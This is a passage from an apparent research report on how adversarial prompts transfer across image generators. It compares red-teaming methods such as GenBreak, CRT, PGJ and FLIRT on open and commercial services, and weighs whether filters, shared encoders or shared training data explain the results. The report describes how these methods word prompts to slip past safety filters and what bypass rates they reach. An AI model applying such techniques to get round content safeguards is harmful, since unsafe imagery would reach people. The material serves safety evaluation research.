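Some companies sell access to an open-weight model and add their own filter. Leonardo.Ai and fal.ai do this with versions of FLUX.1. A tester can run the same weights without the filter to determine, in principle, how much of a failure is due to the filter and how much to the generator.

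Other companies develop models and sell access to them through their own services. Stability AI, for instance, published the weights of Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and also runs a paid service. The generator on such a service may share encoders, training images or even weights with the company's open models. If prompts found on the open models also work on that generator, every explanation of transfer would predict that result.

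The largest companies mostly offer closed models of undisclosed design, such as Google's Nano Banana Pro, ByteDance's Seedream and OpenAI's image models. Outsiders can't even be sure that such a system has a separate text encoder and denoiser, so when it returns an unsafe image, the cause is very hard to trace.

### GenBreak's test on three services

GenBreak reports the fullest published test of transfer from open models to commercial services. Wang and colleagues took prompts that their language models had written for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and tested a sample on Leonardo.Ai, fal.ai and Stability AI. For each search method and category (nudity, violence and hate), they randomly selected 100 prompts and tried each one once on each service.

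The table shows toxic bypass rates, meaning the share of prompts that returned an image rated unsafe. The last column counts only prompts that also contained no word from the researchers' own list of sensitive terms. The 95 per cent intervals were calculated for this report from the sample size of 100.

| Service | Category | Toxic bypass rate | 95% interval | Without listed words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
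| Leonardo.Ai | Nudity | 70% | 60–78% | 65% |
| Leonardo.Ai | Violence | 67% | 57–75% | 61% |
| Leonardo.Ai | Hate | 65% | 55–74% | 56% |
| fal.ai | Nudity | 30% | 22–40% | 27% |
| fal.ai | Violence | 80% | 71–87% | 73% |
| fal.ai | Hate | 75% | 66–82% | 66% |
| Stability AI | Nudity | 47% | 38–57% | 43% |

The peer-reviewed version, which Wang and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2026, has the same figures for the three services. It adds another baseline, PGJ, a simpler method of writing prompts that makes few or no queries to an image generator. PGJ is a useful comparison because it does not tune its prompts to a source model. Its toxic bypass rates on Leonardo.Ai were 8 per cent for nudity, 36 per cent for violence and 5 per cent for hate. On fal.ai they were 11, 47 and 6 per cent. For violence, PGJ's prompts did more than half as well as GenBreak's.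 GenBreak's advantage was much larger for nudity on Leonardo.Ai and for hate on both services.

The intervals for nudity are probably too narrow, because they assume independent prompts. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium rarely drew nudity unless the prompt contained a sensitive word, so Wang and colleagues increased the penalty for such words during training. The resulting prompts were much more alike. On a scale where 0 means all prompts have the same meaning, the nudity prompts for that model scored 0.19, compared with 0.56 for violence and 0.60 for hate.

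The judging is also weak for violence and hate, where one classifier, LlavaGuard, alone determines the verdict. An image counts as unsafe if the classifiers' average score is above 0.5. These two categories have only two classifiers, and LlavaGuard gives either 0 or 1. If it gives 0, the average can't exceed 0.5, and if it gives 1, any score above zero from the other classifier is enough for the image to count as unsafe.

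LlavaGuard also supplied part of the reward during training, so prompts that exploit its errors could appear to transfer. In the CVPR version, human ratings correlated with the judge's scores at 0.71. This suggests the scores are broadly meaningful, but it doesn't measure the judge's error rate on images from any particular service.

### Separating the filter from the generator

In the nudity tests on fal.ai, the service returned images for 42 of GenBreak's 100 prompts, and 30 of the 42 were unsafe. It blocked the other 58, and nobody outside the company knows whether the generator drew anything for them or what it drew. The generator's own unsafe rate could therefore be anywhere from 30 per cent, if all the blocked prompts would have produced harmless images, to 88 per cent, if all would have produced unsafe ones.

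Leonardo.Ai helps narrow this range because it also ran a version of FLUX.1. At least 70 per cent of the nudity prompts produced an unsafe image there. If the two services' generators behave alike, fal.ai's generator would also have produced an unsafe image for about 70 of the 100 prompts, and its filter would have stopped 40 or more of them. Filtering would then account for the entire gap between the services' nudity rates. But this estimate depends on how similar the FLUX versions and settings were. It would be better to check directly by running the 100 prompts on downloaded copies of both versions without a filter.

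fal.ai blocked nothing in the hate category, so its toxic bypass rate of 75 per cent is also the rate at which the generator produced images that the judge classified as hateful. This is the only result from the three services that clearly measures a generator's output unaffected by a filter.

GenBreak did worse in that test than one of its baselines, CRT (curiosity-driven red teaming), which succeeded with 90 per cent of its hate prompts on fal.ai. With 100 prompts per method, a gap of 15 points is unlikely to be due to chance. CRT also trains a language model by reinforcement learning and rewards it for novelty, but it doesn't penalise sensitive words. When Wang and colleagues tested CRT on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, every successful prompt, in every category, contained listed words, so its hate prompts on fal.ai were probably quite direct. An unfiltered generator evidently responds to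 direct requests at least as well as to indirect ones, and GenBreak's indirectness is an advantage only where there is a filter.

Stability AI returned images for 60 per cent of CRT's nudity prompts, but none scored above the threshold. Measured by bypass rate alone, this would count as a 60 per cent success. The generator may have drawn harmless pictures for these prompts, or an image filter may have withheld exactly the unsafe ones, in which case all 40 blocked prompts could have produced nudity. The service did return unsafe images for 47 per cent of GenBreak's prompts, so its generator could produce nudity. Without the blocked images, it is impossible to tell which explanation is correct.

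### How close these figures are to transfer rates

These figures differ from transfer rates because of filtering and also because Wang and colleagues sampled from all the prompts they had tested on the open models, including those that failed there.

On the source models, Wang and colleagues tested 5,000 prompts per category behind three filters of their own, two for text and one for images. On Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the prompts both passed those filters and produced an unsafe image 80.7 per cent of the time for nudity, 89.5 for violence and 95.0 for hate. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the rates were 60.8, 89.7 and 84.6 per cent.

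On fal.ai, 75 of the 100 hate prompts worked. If between 84.6 and 95.0 per cent of the prompts had succeeded on the source model, then about 85 to 95 had succeeded there and 5 to 15 had failed. The 75 may include all of those failures or none, so the true transfer rate is roughly between 70 and 89 per cent, before allowing for the small sample.

These source rates also set a minimum for the repeat rate, which neither version of the test needed to measure directly. The repeat rate is $E[p^2]/E[p]$, which is never smaller than $E[p]$, the average success rate on the source. For hate prompts, the repeat rate must therefore have been at least 85 per cent on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 95 per cent on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. If all the prompts in the fal.ai sample came from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, between 74 and 79 per cent of the successful ones transferred, a loss of at least 16 percentage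 points from the repeat rate. If they all came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, there may have been almost no loss.

Leonardo.Ai let through about as much nudity as the open models did behind three publicly available filters. Its figure was 70 per cent, between the 60.8 and 80.7 per cent that the same kind of prompts achieved on the open models.

A prompt's source model also matters for testing whether shared encoders explain transfer. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium contains both of FLUX.1's encoders, while Stable Diffusion 2.1 contains neither, so only prompts from 3 Medium encounter the same encoders again on fal.ai. Dividing the hate results on fal.ai by source model would be a reasonable test of the encoder explanation without new experiments, because the filter played no part in those results. The pooled results can't test it, but they do show that prompts found on Stable Diffusion models often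 work on FLUX, a separately released family of open models. They provide little evidence about closed designs, because two of the three services ran open FLUX models and the third belongs to the developer of both source models.

### Older closed models

Earlier studies, such as Shahgir et al. and Zhai et al., mostly used DALL·E 2, DALL·E 3 or early versions of Midjourney as closed targets. *MacPrompt* (2026) reports success rates of 65 per cent on DALL·E 3 and 96 per cent on the Chinese service Doubao. These would be transfer rates only if the prompts had come unchanged from another model.

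These results describe the commercial services as they were when tested. A company can change a closed service's generator or filter without changing the product's name, and outsiders cannot rerun the old version. Shahgir and colleagues' token strings failed on DALL·E 3 in 2023, but that is weak evidence about OpenAI's later image models, whose design the company has not published either.

### Closed models in 2026

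In *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2* and other models, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried GenBreak's published prompts on two newer closed models, Nano Banana Pro and Seedream 4.5. They submitted 100 prompts per category, once each, and wrote another 100 per category with PGJ for comparison. The test isn't independent of GenBreak, since Zilong Wang and Xingjun Ma co-wrote both papers, but it used a new judge. Grok 4 Fast, an xAI model that can assess images, scored each picture from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counted as harmful.

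| Category | Target | GenBreak: refused | GenBreak: harmful | Harmful share of returned images | PGJ: refused | PGJ: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | Nano Banana Pro | 2% | 25% | 26% | 3% | 3% |
| Nudity | Seedream 4.5 | 58% | 12% | 29% | 22% | 4% |
| Violence and gore | Nano Banana Pro | 10% | 25% | 28% | 17% | 2% |
| Violence and gore | Seedream 4.5 | 57% | 19% | 44% | 7% | 16% |
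| Hate | Nano Banana Pro | 43% | 33% | 58% | 53% | 4% |
| Hate | Seedream 4.5 | 11% | 84% | 94% | 7% | 23% |

GenBreak's success rates on these two closed models are mostly well below those on the hosted FLUX models, except for hate on Seedream 4.5. The supplement to the CVPR paper, which also covers both models, describes GenBreak's performance across unseen systems as consistent. This is fair in that GenBreak usually beats other methods, but it is hard to accept as a description of the rates themselves, because nudity prompts succeeded 70 per cent of the time on Leonardo.Ai and 12 per cent on Seedream 4.5.

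Some of the drop may come from the change of judge. On the scale Wang and colleagues gave Grok 4 Fast, images of violent acts without blood score at most 0.3, so they can't count as harmful. LlavaGuard's violence category is broader and includes harm and cruelty. The two sets of rates would be comparable only if the same judge had rated both sets of images.

The age of the prompts may also explain some of this. The safety report used prompts that were already public, so Google and ByteDance could have tested their filters against them. Seedream 4.5 refused 57 per cent of GenBreak's violence prompts and 58 per cent of its nudity prompts, but only 7 and 22 per cent of PGJ's. If a developer blocks a published list of prompts, its model will look safer when tested on that list than on new prompts found by the same search.

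The closed models also fail to produce harmful images in different ways. Nano Banana Pro returned an image for 98 of the 100 nudity prompts, but only 25 of the images were harmful. In their safety report, Ma and colleagues infer from the outputs that the model tends to reinterpret a nudity prompt or leave out the explicit parts instead of refusing. If a hidden step rewrites the prompt, the generator never receives the original, and testers can't tell from a low rate of harmful images whether the generator shares a weakness with Stable Diffusion. A generator that received the original prompt but had never learned to draw nudity could produce the same low rate.

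Filtering plays a larger part on Seedream 4.5, which refused over half of the nudity and violence prompts but only 11 per cent of the hate prompts. Of the remaining 89 hate prompts, 84 gave a harmful image. This rate is close to those on the source models, although a different judge assigned it. A closed model's transfer rate can therefore look almost perfect for one kind of content and poor for another. Architecture can't explain this difference, since it is the same in both cases.

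The safety report states that Nano Banana Pro "consistently refuses" prompts for hate imagery, but by its own figures the model refused 43 per cent of GenBreak's prompts and returned a harmful image for 33 per cent. Its headline "worst-case" rows also combine the lowest refusal rate from one method with the highest harmful rate from another. As a result, the three worst-case shares for nudity on Seedream 4.5 add up to only 64 per cent. The figures used earlier in this report come from the rows for individual methods, each of which describes an actual test.

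#### Plain requests as a baseline

The safety report also includes a test of the same targets with plain requests, which transfer studies usually lack. The 315 openly harmful prompts come from the T2ISafety benchmark and cover eight categories. Nano Banana Pro and Seedream 4.5 both refused about 21 per cent of them. The report counts refusals as safe, and by that measure Nano Banana Pro was safe on 52 per cent of the prompts and Seedream 4.5 on 40 per cent. In the violence category, the unsafe rate was above 69 per cent.

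GenBreak's violence prompts, which a trained model had optimised on another generator, had lower harmful rates (25 and 19 per cent) than the benchmark's direct requests for violent pictures. The results are hard to compare directly, because the benchmark has its own judge and the adversarial test covers gore. According to the safety report, both models commonly draw fights but mostly leave out blood and injuries, so a picture of a fight could be unsafe in one test and harmless in the other.

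GenBreak's 25 per cent in the table should be compared with the rate for plain requests for gore, scored by the same judge. Without that baseline, it is unclear how much the search on Stable Diffusion contributed to the harmful images from Nano Banana Pro.

In *TYPO*, Xie, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested transfer between closed models, using GPT-Image-2, Nano Banana Pro, Qwen-Image-2 and Seedream 5.0 Lite, but they studied a different kind of harm, dangerous text that is readable in the image.

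### Why GenBreak's prompts carried over

Wang and colleagues say GenBreak succeeds on commercial services mainly because its prompts avoid the words that text filters detect and produce unsafe images so reliably that one attempt is usually enough. The results on the five services allow a rough test of both explanations.

#### Wording

CRT's results on fal.ai support the idea that wording matters for getting past filters. CRT did better than GenBreak where nothing was blocked, as one would expect if avoiding sensitive words makes prompts less effective and helps only against a filter.

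Within GenBreak's own prompts, the listed words seem to make little difference to which prompts get through. If a strict service blocked prompts because of these words, an especially large share of the successful prompts there should be free of them. That share was, if anything, slightly lower on the three commercial services, at 86 to 93 per cent, than on the source models, at 93 to 96 per cent. The test is weak because nearly all the prompts were free of listed words to begin with, and the services may look for other words. PGJ's results point the same way, at least for violence. Of its 47 prompts that produced unsafe images on fal.ai, 40 contained a listed word.

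The results on closed models fit this explanation even less well. On Nano Banana Pro, GenBreak's nudity prompts had a refusal rate of 2 per cent and PGJ's had 3 per cent, yet GenBreak's produced about eight times as many harmful images, so avoiding refusal can't explain the difference. On Seedream 4.5, GenBreak's prompts drew more refusals than PGJ's in all three categories and still produced more harmful images in each.

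#### Reliability

The second explanation fits these results better. GenBreak differed from PGJ mainly in the content of the images it obtained, and much less in how many it obtained. Among the images the two closed models returned, GenBreak's were harmful more often than PGJ's in all six comparisons. For nudity on Nano Banana Pro, 26 per cent of GenBreak's images were harmful and 3 per cent of PGJ's. For hate on Seedream 4.5, the shares were 94 and 25 per cent.

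A prompt may often produce harmful images for either of two reasons. It may work with almost any starting noise, or it may ask for something so extreme that even a toned-down version exceeds the threshold for harm. GenBreak's training rewarded high toxicity scores, so it would have encouraged both. Only the first is what Wang and colleagues mean by reliability.

CRT's results also complicate the explanation. Its nudity images on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium had an average toxicity of 0.85, nearly as high as GenBreak's 0.90, but Stability AI's service returned no unsafe image for any of its prompts. High toxicity on the source model was clearly not enough for these prompts to transfer. An image filter could account for this, but the explanation would then have to include the filter.

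A better test would vary reliability within a single method. Researchers could run each GenBreak prompt on its source model with ten seeds, group the prompts by how many of the ten images were unsafe, and compare the groups on a hosted FLUX model. If prompts that succeed ten times out of ten transfer much better than those that succeed six times, reliability matters. Running the same prompts on downloaded FLUX weights would show whether the advantage comes from the generator or from the service's filter.

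## Whether shared training data explains transfer

GenBreak's prompts, found on Stable Diffusion models, often worked on hosted versions of FLUX.1. Perhaps the models were trained on many of the same images, but outsiders can't check this because FLUX's developer has not disclosed the training data. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), a study of faster image generators, notes that developers usually give no detailed information about training data. The evidence therefore comes mostly from researchers' audits of open image collections and from generators they trained on filtered data.

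### Ability and association

The shared-data explanation combines two claims. The first is that generators trained on the same collection all learned to draw nudity or violence from the images in it. The second is that they also learned the same links between particular words and those images. For example, if most captions mentioning a certain town belong to war photographs, a model trained on them may add casualties to a picture of the town even when the prompt doesn't ask for any. Other models trained on the same captions would tend to do the same.

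Only the association claim explains why a particular harmless-looking prompt transfers. The ability to draw violence explains only why two generators both respond to an open request for it. In the transfer-rate formula given earlier, ability mainly raises the target's average success rate, $E[q]$, while shared associations raise the covariance. This separation is imperfect because a mixture of open and vague requests will produce some covariance between any two capable generators.

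### What the collections contain and what developers removed

LAION-400M, a forerunner of LAION-5B, contains about 414 million captioned images from the web. *Multimodal datasets* (2021), an early audit, reports that searches of the dataset regularly returned pornographic and violent images, even when the search terms seemed harmless. *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023) examined hateful content in LAION-400M and in LAION-2B (en), the main source of training data for Stable Diffusion 1.4. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) says these audits found significant rates of hateful content, explicit images, stereotypes and racial slurs. It also reports that the researcher Thiel identified thousands of images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, which led to the dataset's withdrawal in December 2023.

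A vetted edition of LAION, Re-LAION, followed. *MONET* (2026), an open dataset that draws on LAION, kept only the LAION images that were also in Re-LAION, which excluded 1.29 million. Detectors of explicit content then removed another 1.19 million. Together, the two steps removed about 2 per cent of the pool. How much unsafe content appears to remain depends on how it is measured. Friedrich and colleagues checked 1.5 million photographs from MONET. None scored above 0.5 for explicit content on the dataset's own scores, but at least one of four safety classifiers flagged 6.1 per cent. The two results are compatible because those classifiers cover more than nudity.

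OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that the company trained classifiers to filter out sexual and graphically violent images and set them to miss as little as possible. The classifiers removed roughly 5 per cent of the dataset, most of it harmless. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that the company relaxed these broad filters for the next model and added narrower ones, for instance for hateful imagery. Stability AI relaxed its filter for Stable Diffusion 2.1 because the stricter filter for version 2.0 had removed so many pictures of people that users struggled to generate good ones.

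Filters also miss some images. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) trained generators on datasets from which they had filtered pictures of children. They found that the best detector caught only 94 per cent of such pictures and that filtering gave limited protection. It also changed how the models depicted some related everyday words. They cite earlier work in which the filtered Stable Diffusion 2 models still produced explicit images.

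### Whether unsafe training images give generators the ability

*Unsafe Diffusion* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to connect unsafe output with training data. The researchers gave four generators the same four sets of prompts: 500 toxic posts from the message board 4chan, 404 prompts from Lexica (a website that collects Stable Diffusion images with their prompts), 30 prompts built from a template, and 500 harmless photo captions. They generated three images per prompt and used their own classifier to look for sexual, violent, disturbing, hateful and political content. It flagged 14.56 per cent of all the images. They also ran the classifier on 700,000 images sampled from each model's training data.

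| Generator | Training data | Training images flagged | Output flagged, all prompts | Output flagged, Lexica prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | LAION-aesthetics | 5.29% | 18.92% | 39.27% |
| Latent Diffusion | LAION-400M | 5.80% | 15.53% | 24.75% |
| "DALL·E 2" | LAION-2B | 5.66% | 7.16% | 13.61% |
| DALL·E mini | Three collections from outside LAION | 3.46% | 16.64% | 33.25% |

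The model listed as DALL·E 2 is an open replica, because OpenAI never released the original. Its result of 7.16 per cent is therefore not evidence about OpenAI's filters.

Qu and colleagues' comparison of four models does not support their claim that unsafe training images are the root cause of unsafe output. Models with a larger share of flagged training images tended to produce a slightly smaller share of flagged output (rank correlation, Kendall's tau, of −0.33). With only four models, this is weak evidence either way, because random orderings would give a value at least that negative 38 per cent of the time. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that the training shares don't explain why the models differ.

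The shares of unsafe images in the training data are also uncertain. The classifier's precision and recall on hand-labelled images imply that it wrongly flagged about 4 per cent of the safe ones, slightly less than the total share it flagged in the training data. It probably did better on ordinary photographs, since it flagged only 0.5 per cent of the images generated from harmless captions, but nobody measured its error rate on the training images. Political pictures made up 60 to 75 per cent of the training images it flagged, and sexually explicit ones were at most 0.67 per cent of any collection.

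The figures for sexual content fit the ability claim better than the overall figures do. DALL·E mini had the lowest share of explicit images in its training data (0.10 per cent, against 0.48 to 0.67 for the others) and in its output (0.63 per cent, against 2.16 to 5.85).

A proper test changes only the training data. OpenAI did this with GLIDE, an earlier image generator, by training one copy on unfiltered data and another on filtered data with identical settings. The filtered copy generally produced less explicit or graphic content when asked for it, though OpenAI published no rates.

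Friedrich and colleagues have published rates of unsafe output. They trained seven main versions of a model that differ only in their training images, and others with stricter filters, real photographs or different text encoders. They used LlavaGuard to label the training images and to assess the output. The last column of the table combines harmless and adversarial prompts.

| Training images | Flagged by LlavaGuard | Unsafe output |
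|---|---|---|
| 6.7 million, synthetic, safe according to all four classifiers | 0% | 13.6% |
| 7.9 million, synthetic, filtered | 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.5 million, real photographs, filtered | 0% | 23.1% |
| 7.9 million, synthetic, unfiltered | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 8.2 million, synthetic, unsafe images repeated | 5.0% | 25.5% |
| 8.6 million, synthetic, unsafe images repeated | 9.6% | 26.4% |

The ability claim is partly right, because unsafe training images clearly increase unsafe output. Their proportion matters more than their number. When the researchers put the 96,000 unsafe images from the unfiltered set into a set of only one million images, unsafe output rose from 20.6 to 26.2 per cent.

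But most of a model's ability to generate unsafe pictures doesn't come from unsafe training images. When 1.2 per cent of the training images were unsafe, 20.6 per cent of the output was unsafe. A model trained without any flagged images still reached 16.6 per cent, four-fifths as much, so it is misleading to describe the step from 1.2 to 20.6 per cent as a 17-fold amplification, as Friedrich and colleagues do. Unsafe images that the filter missed are unlikely to explain the 16.6 per cent, since the strictest filter lowered the rate by only three more points. Further training on about 3,000 safe, attractive pictures raised the filtered model's rate from 16.6 to 25.3 per cent. Two models could therefore both generate unsafe pictures without sharing any unsafe training images.

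Across the seven main versions, nudity and sexual content followed the share of unsafe training images most closely, while hate and self-harm showed no clear trend. This might help explain why Seedream 4.5 produced harmful images much more often from hate prompts than from nudity prompts. Such a gap would be expected if ByteDance removed nude pictures from the training data but did little about hateful ones, though a hidden safeguard could also produce it.

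In the same experiment, removing the unsafe images from the training data lowered unsafe output by 3.4 to 4.1 percentage points, depending on which of three text encoders was used. Replacing CLIP with SafeCLIP lowered it by 5.1 points on filtered data and 5.5 on unfiltered data. The two effects were nearly additive, so the training data and the text encoder both matter in this generator.

The differences between training sets appear real. For three of the sets, retraining with a different seed changed the rates by at most 0.4 points. A larger published grid of five training seeds by five generation seeds looks faulty because its first row and first column contain identical figures for both training sets. Felix Friedrich also works for Black Forest Labs, which develops FLUX and has an interest in how much responsibility falls on training data.

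### Whether generators learn the same word associations

Evidence that models pick up word associations from their data is good, but nearly all of it is about gender. When OpenAI gave both copies of GLIDE the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered copy drew mostly men and the filtered copy almost only men. The filter looked only at images, yet it had reduced the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14 per cent and that of "man" by 6 per cent. The company then gave more weight during training to the kinds of image that the filter had removed too often:

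$$w(\text{image}) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid \text{image})}{P(\text{filtered} \mid \text{image})}$$

An image that is four times as likely to come from the unfiltered set, according to a classifier, therefore counts four times. With these weights, the word frequencies returned to within about 1 per cent of their original values. After further training, the filtered model's pictures were much closer to those of the unfiltered one, so reweighting the data largely reversed the shift in association that filtering had caused.

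Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, measured such links on a much larger scale. They labelled the perceived gender of the nearly 200 million people in LAION-400M. For each of many occupations and social roles, they calculated how often images captioned with that word showed women rather than men. They then generated up to 500 images of each role with Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4, stopping once they had 100 usable ones, and compared the proportion of women in these images with that in the training images. The correlation was 0.80 for both models, so a linear fit accounts for about 64 per cent of the variation between roles.

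If two generators each followed the data this closely and their remaining differences from it were independent, their gender proportions would correlate at $0.80 \times 0.80 = 0.64$. Shared data could therefore produce a substantial correlation between models. But other web collections probably contain much the same stereotypes. Both generators in the study learned from LAION images, so the study can't show whether a model trained on a different collection would have matched the LAION figures as closely.

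*The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) shows that the wording around a word also matters. Women appeared in 25 per cent of the images for "engineer" in LAION but 10 per cent of those generated by Stable Diffusion. Many of the captions mentioned gender, unlike the prompts, and the model's apparent exaggeration disappeared when those captions were excluded. A model therefore seems to learn which images usually accompany a style of caption, so counting a single word across all captions can give the wrong prediction for a particular prompt.

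The evidence is much weaker for unsafe content. Girrbach and colleagues found that men appeared 57 per cent more often than expected in dataset images whose captions contained crime-related words, and people perceived as Middle Eastern appeared about three times as often as expected. The researchers did not test whether the generators reproduce these patterns, and their attempt to trace racial bias from data to models was inconclusive. The harmless searches that returned pornography from LAION-400M suggest that the dataset contains unsafe associations, but errors in the search tool may have contributed.

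OpenAI observed similar behavior in an early version of DALL·E 3, which occasionally responded to harmless prompts with suggestive pictures, especially of women. This shows that a commercial model can associate harmless prompts with suggestive images, but the source of these associations is unclear because OpenAI didn't trace the pictures to particular captions.

Friedrich and colleagues' results suggest that strong associations of this kind are rare. Harmless prompts produced flagged images about 1 per cent of the time, whether 9.6 per cent of the training images were unsafe or none were. The rate should have risen if models routinely learned to associate unsafe training images with ordinary words. A search that tries thousands of prompts could still find exceptions that a sample of 1,000 would miss.

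The captions are a more serious limitation. Language models generated much of the training text in that experiment from the pictures, including captions for the real photographs. Such captions probably describe an explicit picture as explicit. On the web, the text attached to such a picture may instead be a name, a place or an advertising slogan, which could link a harmless word to unsafe content. Training the same generator on the original web captions would be a fairer test of the association claim.

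#### CLIP's part in choosing the data

Even a proven association in LAION would not show whether the data or the encoder explains transfer. According to *Multimodal datasets*, LAION discarded every image-caption pair with a CLIP similarity below 0.3 when it assembled its 400-million-image collection. Pairs that matched CLIP's associations were therefore more likely to remain. *Who's in and who's out?* cites hypothetical examples from an earlier audit in which a misogynist or racist description of an image would pass this filter and a reasonable one would fail.

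CLIP models helped select Stable Diffusion 1.4's training images, and a CLIP model also serves as its text encoder. CLIP itself learned its associations from captioned web images. *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that occupations CLIP associates with one gender are skewed toward the same gender in LAION-400M's captions. If two generators link the same harmless word to violence, the link could come from the denoisers' training images, the text encoder's training images, or the use of CLIP to select images for both denoisers.

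### Whether transfer is evidence of shared data

If shared training data explained transfer, prompts should transfer less often between models trained on different collections. The Lexica prompts in *Unsafe Diffusion* allow a rough check, because people wrote them for Stable Diffusion, which was trained on LAION images. Their success rate was 39 per cent on Stable Diffusion and 33 per cent on DALL·E mini, which was trained on other collections. It was only 25 and 14 per cent on the two other models trained on LAION images, the opposite of what the shared-data explanation predicts.

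The check has weaknesses. Qu and colleagues collected the prompts by keyword and did not select those that had succeeded on Stable Diffusion, so the figures are not transfer rates. DALL·E mini's unsafe images were also of a different kind, often disturbing and seldom sexual, and a weak generator can produce a disturbing face by accident. Still, models without a common dataset can produce unsafe images at similar rates from the same prompts.

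Shared data does not guarantee transfer either, since the token strings of Shahgir and colleagues failed between two models trained on LAION images.

Comparing successive versions of a model rarely isolates the effect of the data, because developers usually change several things at once. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* announced both a new text encoder and a filter against adult content. If a nudity prompt works on version 1.4 and fails on 2.0, either change could be the reason. Versions 2.0 and 2.1 are a better pair, because they use the same encoder and 2.1's looser filter is one of the main differences. But Stability AI made 2.1 by training 2.0 further, so many prompts would probably work on both regardless of what the new images contained. Further training can also increase unsafe output by itself, as it did with the 3,000 safe pictures.

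The inference is weaker still for commercial generators. OpenAI describes the data for DALL·E 3 only as publicly available and licensed images with captions. Any two large collections of public web images probably overlap, so it is nearly always reasonable to suspect shared data and almost impossible to rule it out. Developers also train on images made by other generators. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium was trained partly on synthetic images, and most of the models trained by Friedrich and colleagues used only the output of generators such as FLUX and Midjourney. A model might pick up another model's associations this way even if the two had no training photographs in common.

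Existing data may be enough to measure transfer rates between different training sets. Friedrich and colleagues ran the same prompts on all their versions and offer the images and verdicts to other researchers. Anyone with access could count how many of the prompts that succeeded on one version also succeeded on another. That count would need to be compared with how often prompts succeed again on the same version, because success depends heavily on chance. When the researchers ran 256 of the prompts with 16 seeds each on the fully filtered version, 57 per cent never produced an unsafe image and only 2 per cent did so every time. The prompts that worked at least once succeeded with a little over a third of the seeds on average, so many of them would fail on a second attempt even with no change in the training data.

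## Explanations of transfer that need no shared defect

The encoder and training-data explanations both assume that two generators share a fault, but prompts could also transfer without a shared fault. A prompt may describe an unsafe picture that any competent generator would draw. Both generators may produce harmless pictures that the same judge wrongly labels unsafe. Or the same filter may protect both generators, so a prompt that gets past it on one will get past it on the other.

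### Plain description

Some of FLIRT's results suggest that plain description matters. When Mehrabi and colleagues started the search with example prompts that described the unwanted picture in detail, 93.2 per cent of the resulting prompts succeeded on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The rate fell to 79.3 per cent when the examples were less detailed, and to 69.5 per cent when the instruction was less detailed too.

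They also measured how overt the prompts were, using the Perspective API, a service for moderating online comments that rates how toxic a text is. In a second set of runs, they added a constraint that rewarded the search for keeping this rating low. All figures are percentages of the prompts generated.

| Found on | Toxic text, no constraint | Success, no constraint | Toxic text, with constraint | Success, with constraint |
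|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.4 | 82.7 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 53.6 |
| SLD-weak | 43.6 | 84.7 | 0.0 | 98.2 |
| SLD-medium | 11.5 | 82.0 | 0.4 | 72.7 |
| SLD-strong | 1.2 | 86.8 | 0.5 | 70.0 |
| SLD-max | 18.8 | 36.2 | 1.8 | 21.6 |

Without the constraint, most prompts found on plain Stable Diffusion were toxic text, but almost none of those found on SLD-strong were. Yet 99.4 per cent of the successful SLD-strong prompts also worked on plain Stable Diffusion. If both figures come from the same run, at least 98 per cent of those prompts were non-toxic and transferred. Despite their difference in toxicity, the two sets also had similar success rates on SLD-max, at 54.7 per cent for prompts from plain Stable Diffusion and 55.6 per cent for those from SLD-strong. Toxic wording therefore can't fully explain transfer.

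The toxicity table rules out abusive language as the cause of transfer, but not plain description, because a prompt can plainly describe an unsafe picture without being toxic text. Several of the example prompts that Mehrabi and colleagues print mention a dead or injured person in a short, neutral sentence, which a tool built to catch abusive comments may well rate as harmless. Plain descriptions can also get past text filters. Ma and colleagues print AdvPIE prompts that all passed a commercial service's moderation, and many of them openly describe blood and suffering.

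Repeated prompts also make the table weaker evidence. If a search settles on a few reliable prompts that happen to be non-toxic, the toxic share will be close to zero whatever the model. This may have happened on SLD-weak, where success rose from 84.7 to 98.2 per cent under the constraint, even though a constraint should make the search harder. Mehrabi and colleagues don't report how many prompts in these runs were distinct.

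Overt prompts from CRT, one of GenBreak's baselines, allow a more direct comparison. When Wang and colleagues put their own filters around Stable Diffusion 2.1, only 0.2 per cent of CRT's violence prompts got an unsafe image past them. On fal.ai, which blocked only one of 100, 74 per cent produced an unsafe image, close to GenBreak's 80 per cent. With almost no filtering, overt requests were enough, as they were for hate.

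Even token strings may work partly because of their ordinary meaning. Chin and colleagues acknowledge that P4D's prompts can contain sensitive words associated with the target. They also tested the P4D-K nudity prompts that had worked on all four safety-modified models on three other systems. The success rates were 56.1 per cent on Stable Diffusion XL, 30.7 per cent on Midjourney and 8.8 per cent on DALL·E 3. They did not report success rates on these three systems for the starting prompts, whose words P4D-K keeps, so it's unclear whether the added tokens helped at all.

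There is a parallel in models that take images and text as input and answer in text. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that text written to make one such model give forbidden answers could also work on others. Images optimised for the same purpose hardly transferred, even when they were optimised on eight models at once. The paper's explanation is that these models have text input in common, while each converts images into its own internal signals. This supports the idea that shared language is enough for transfer. But transfer also seemed somewhat stronger between models built on the same language model, so a shared component may still have contributed.

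Because some requests describe a picture more clearly than others, prompts' success rates on two generators will be somewhat correlated even if the generators share no defect. To find evidence of a shared defect, a researcher has to show that the found prompts succeed more often on the target generator than equally clear requests for the same picture.

### The same judge for search and test

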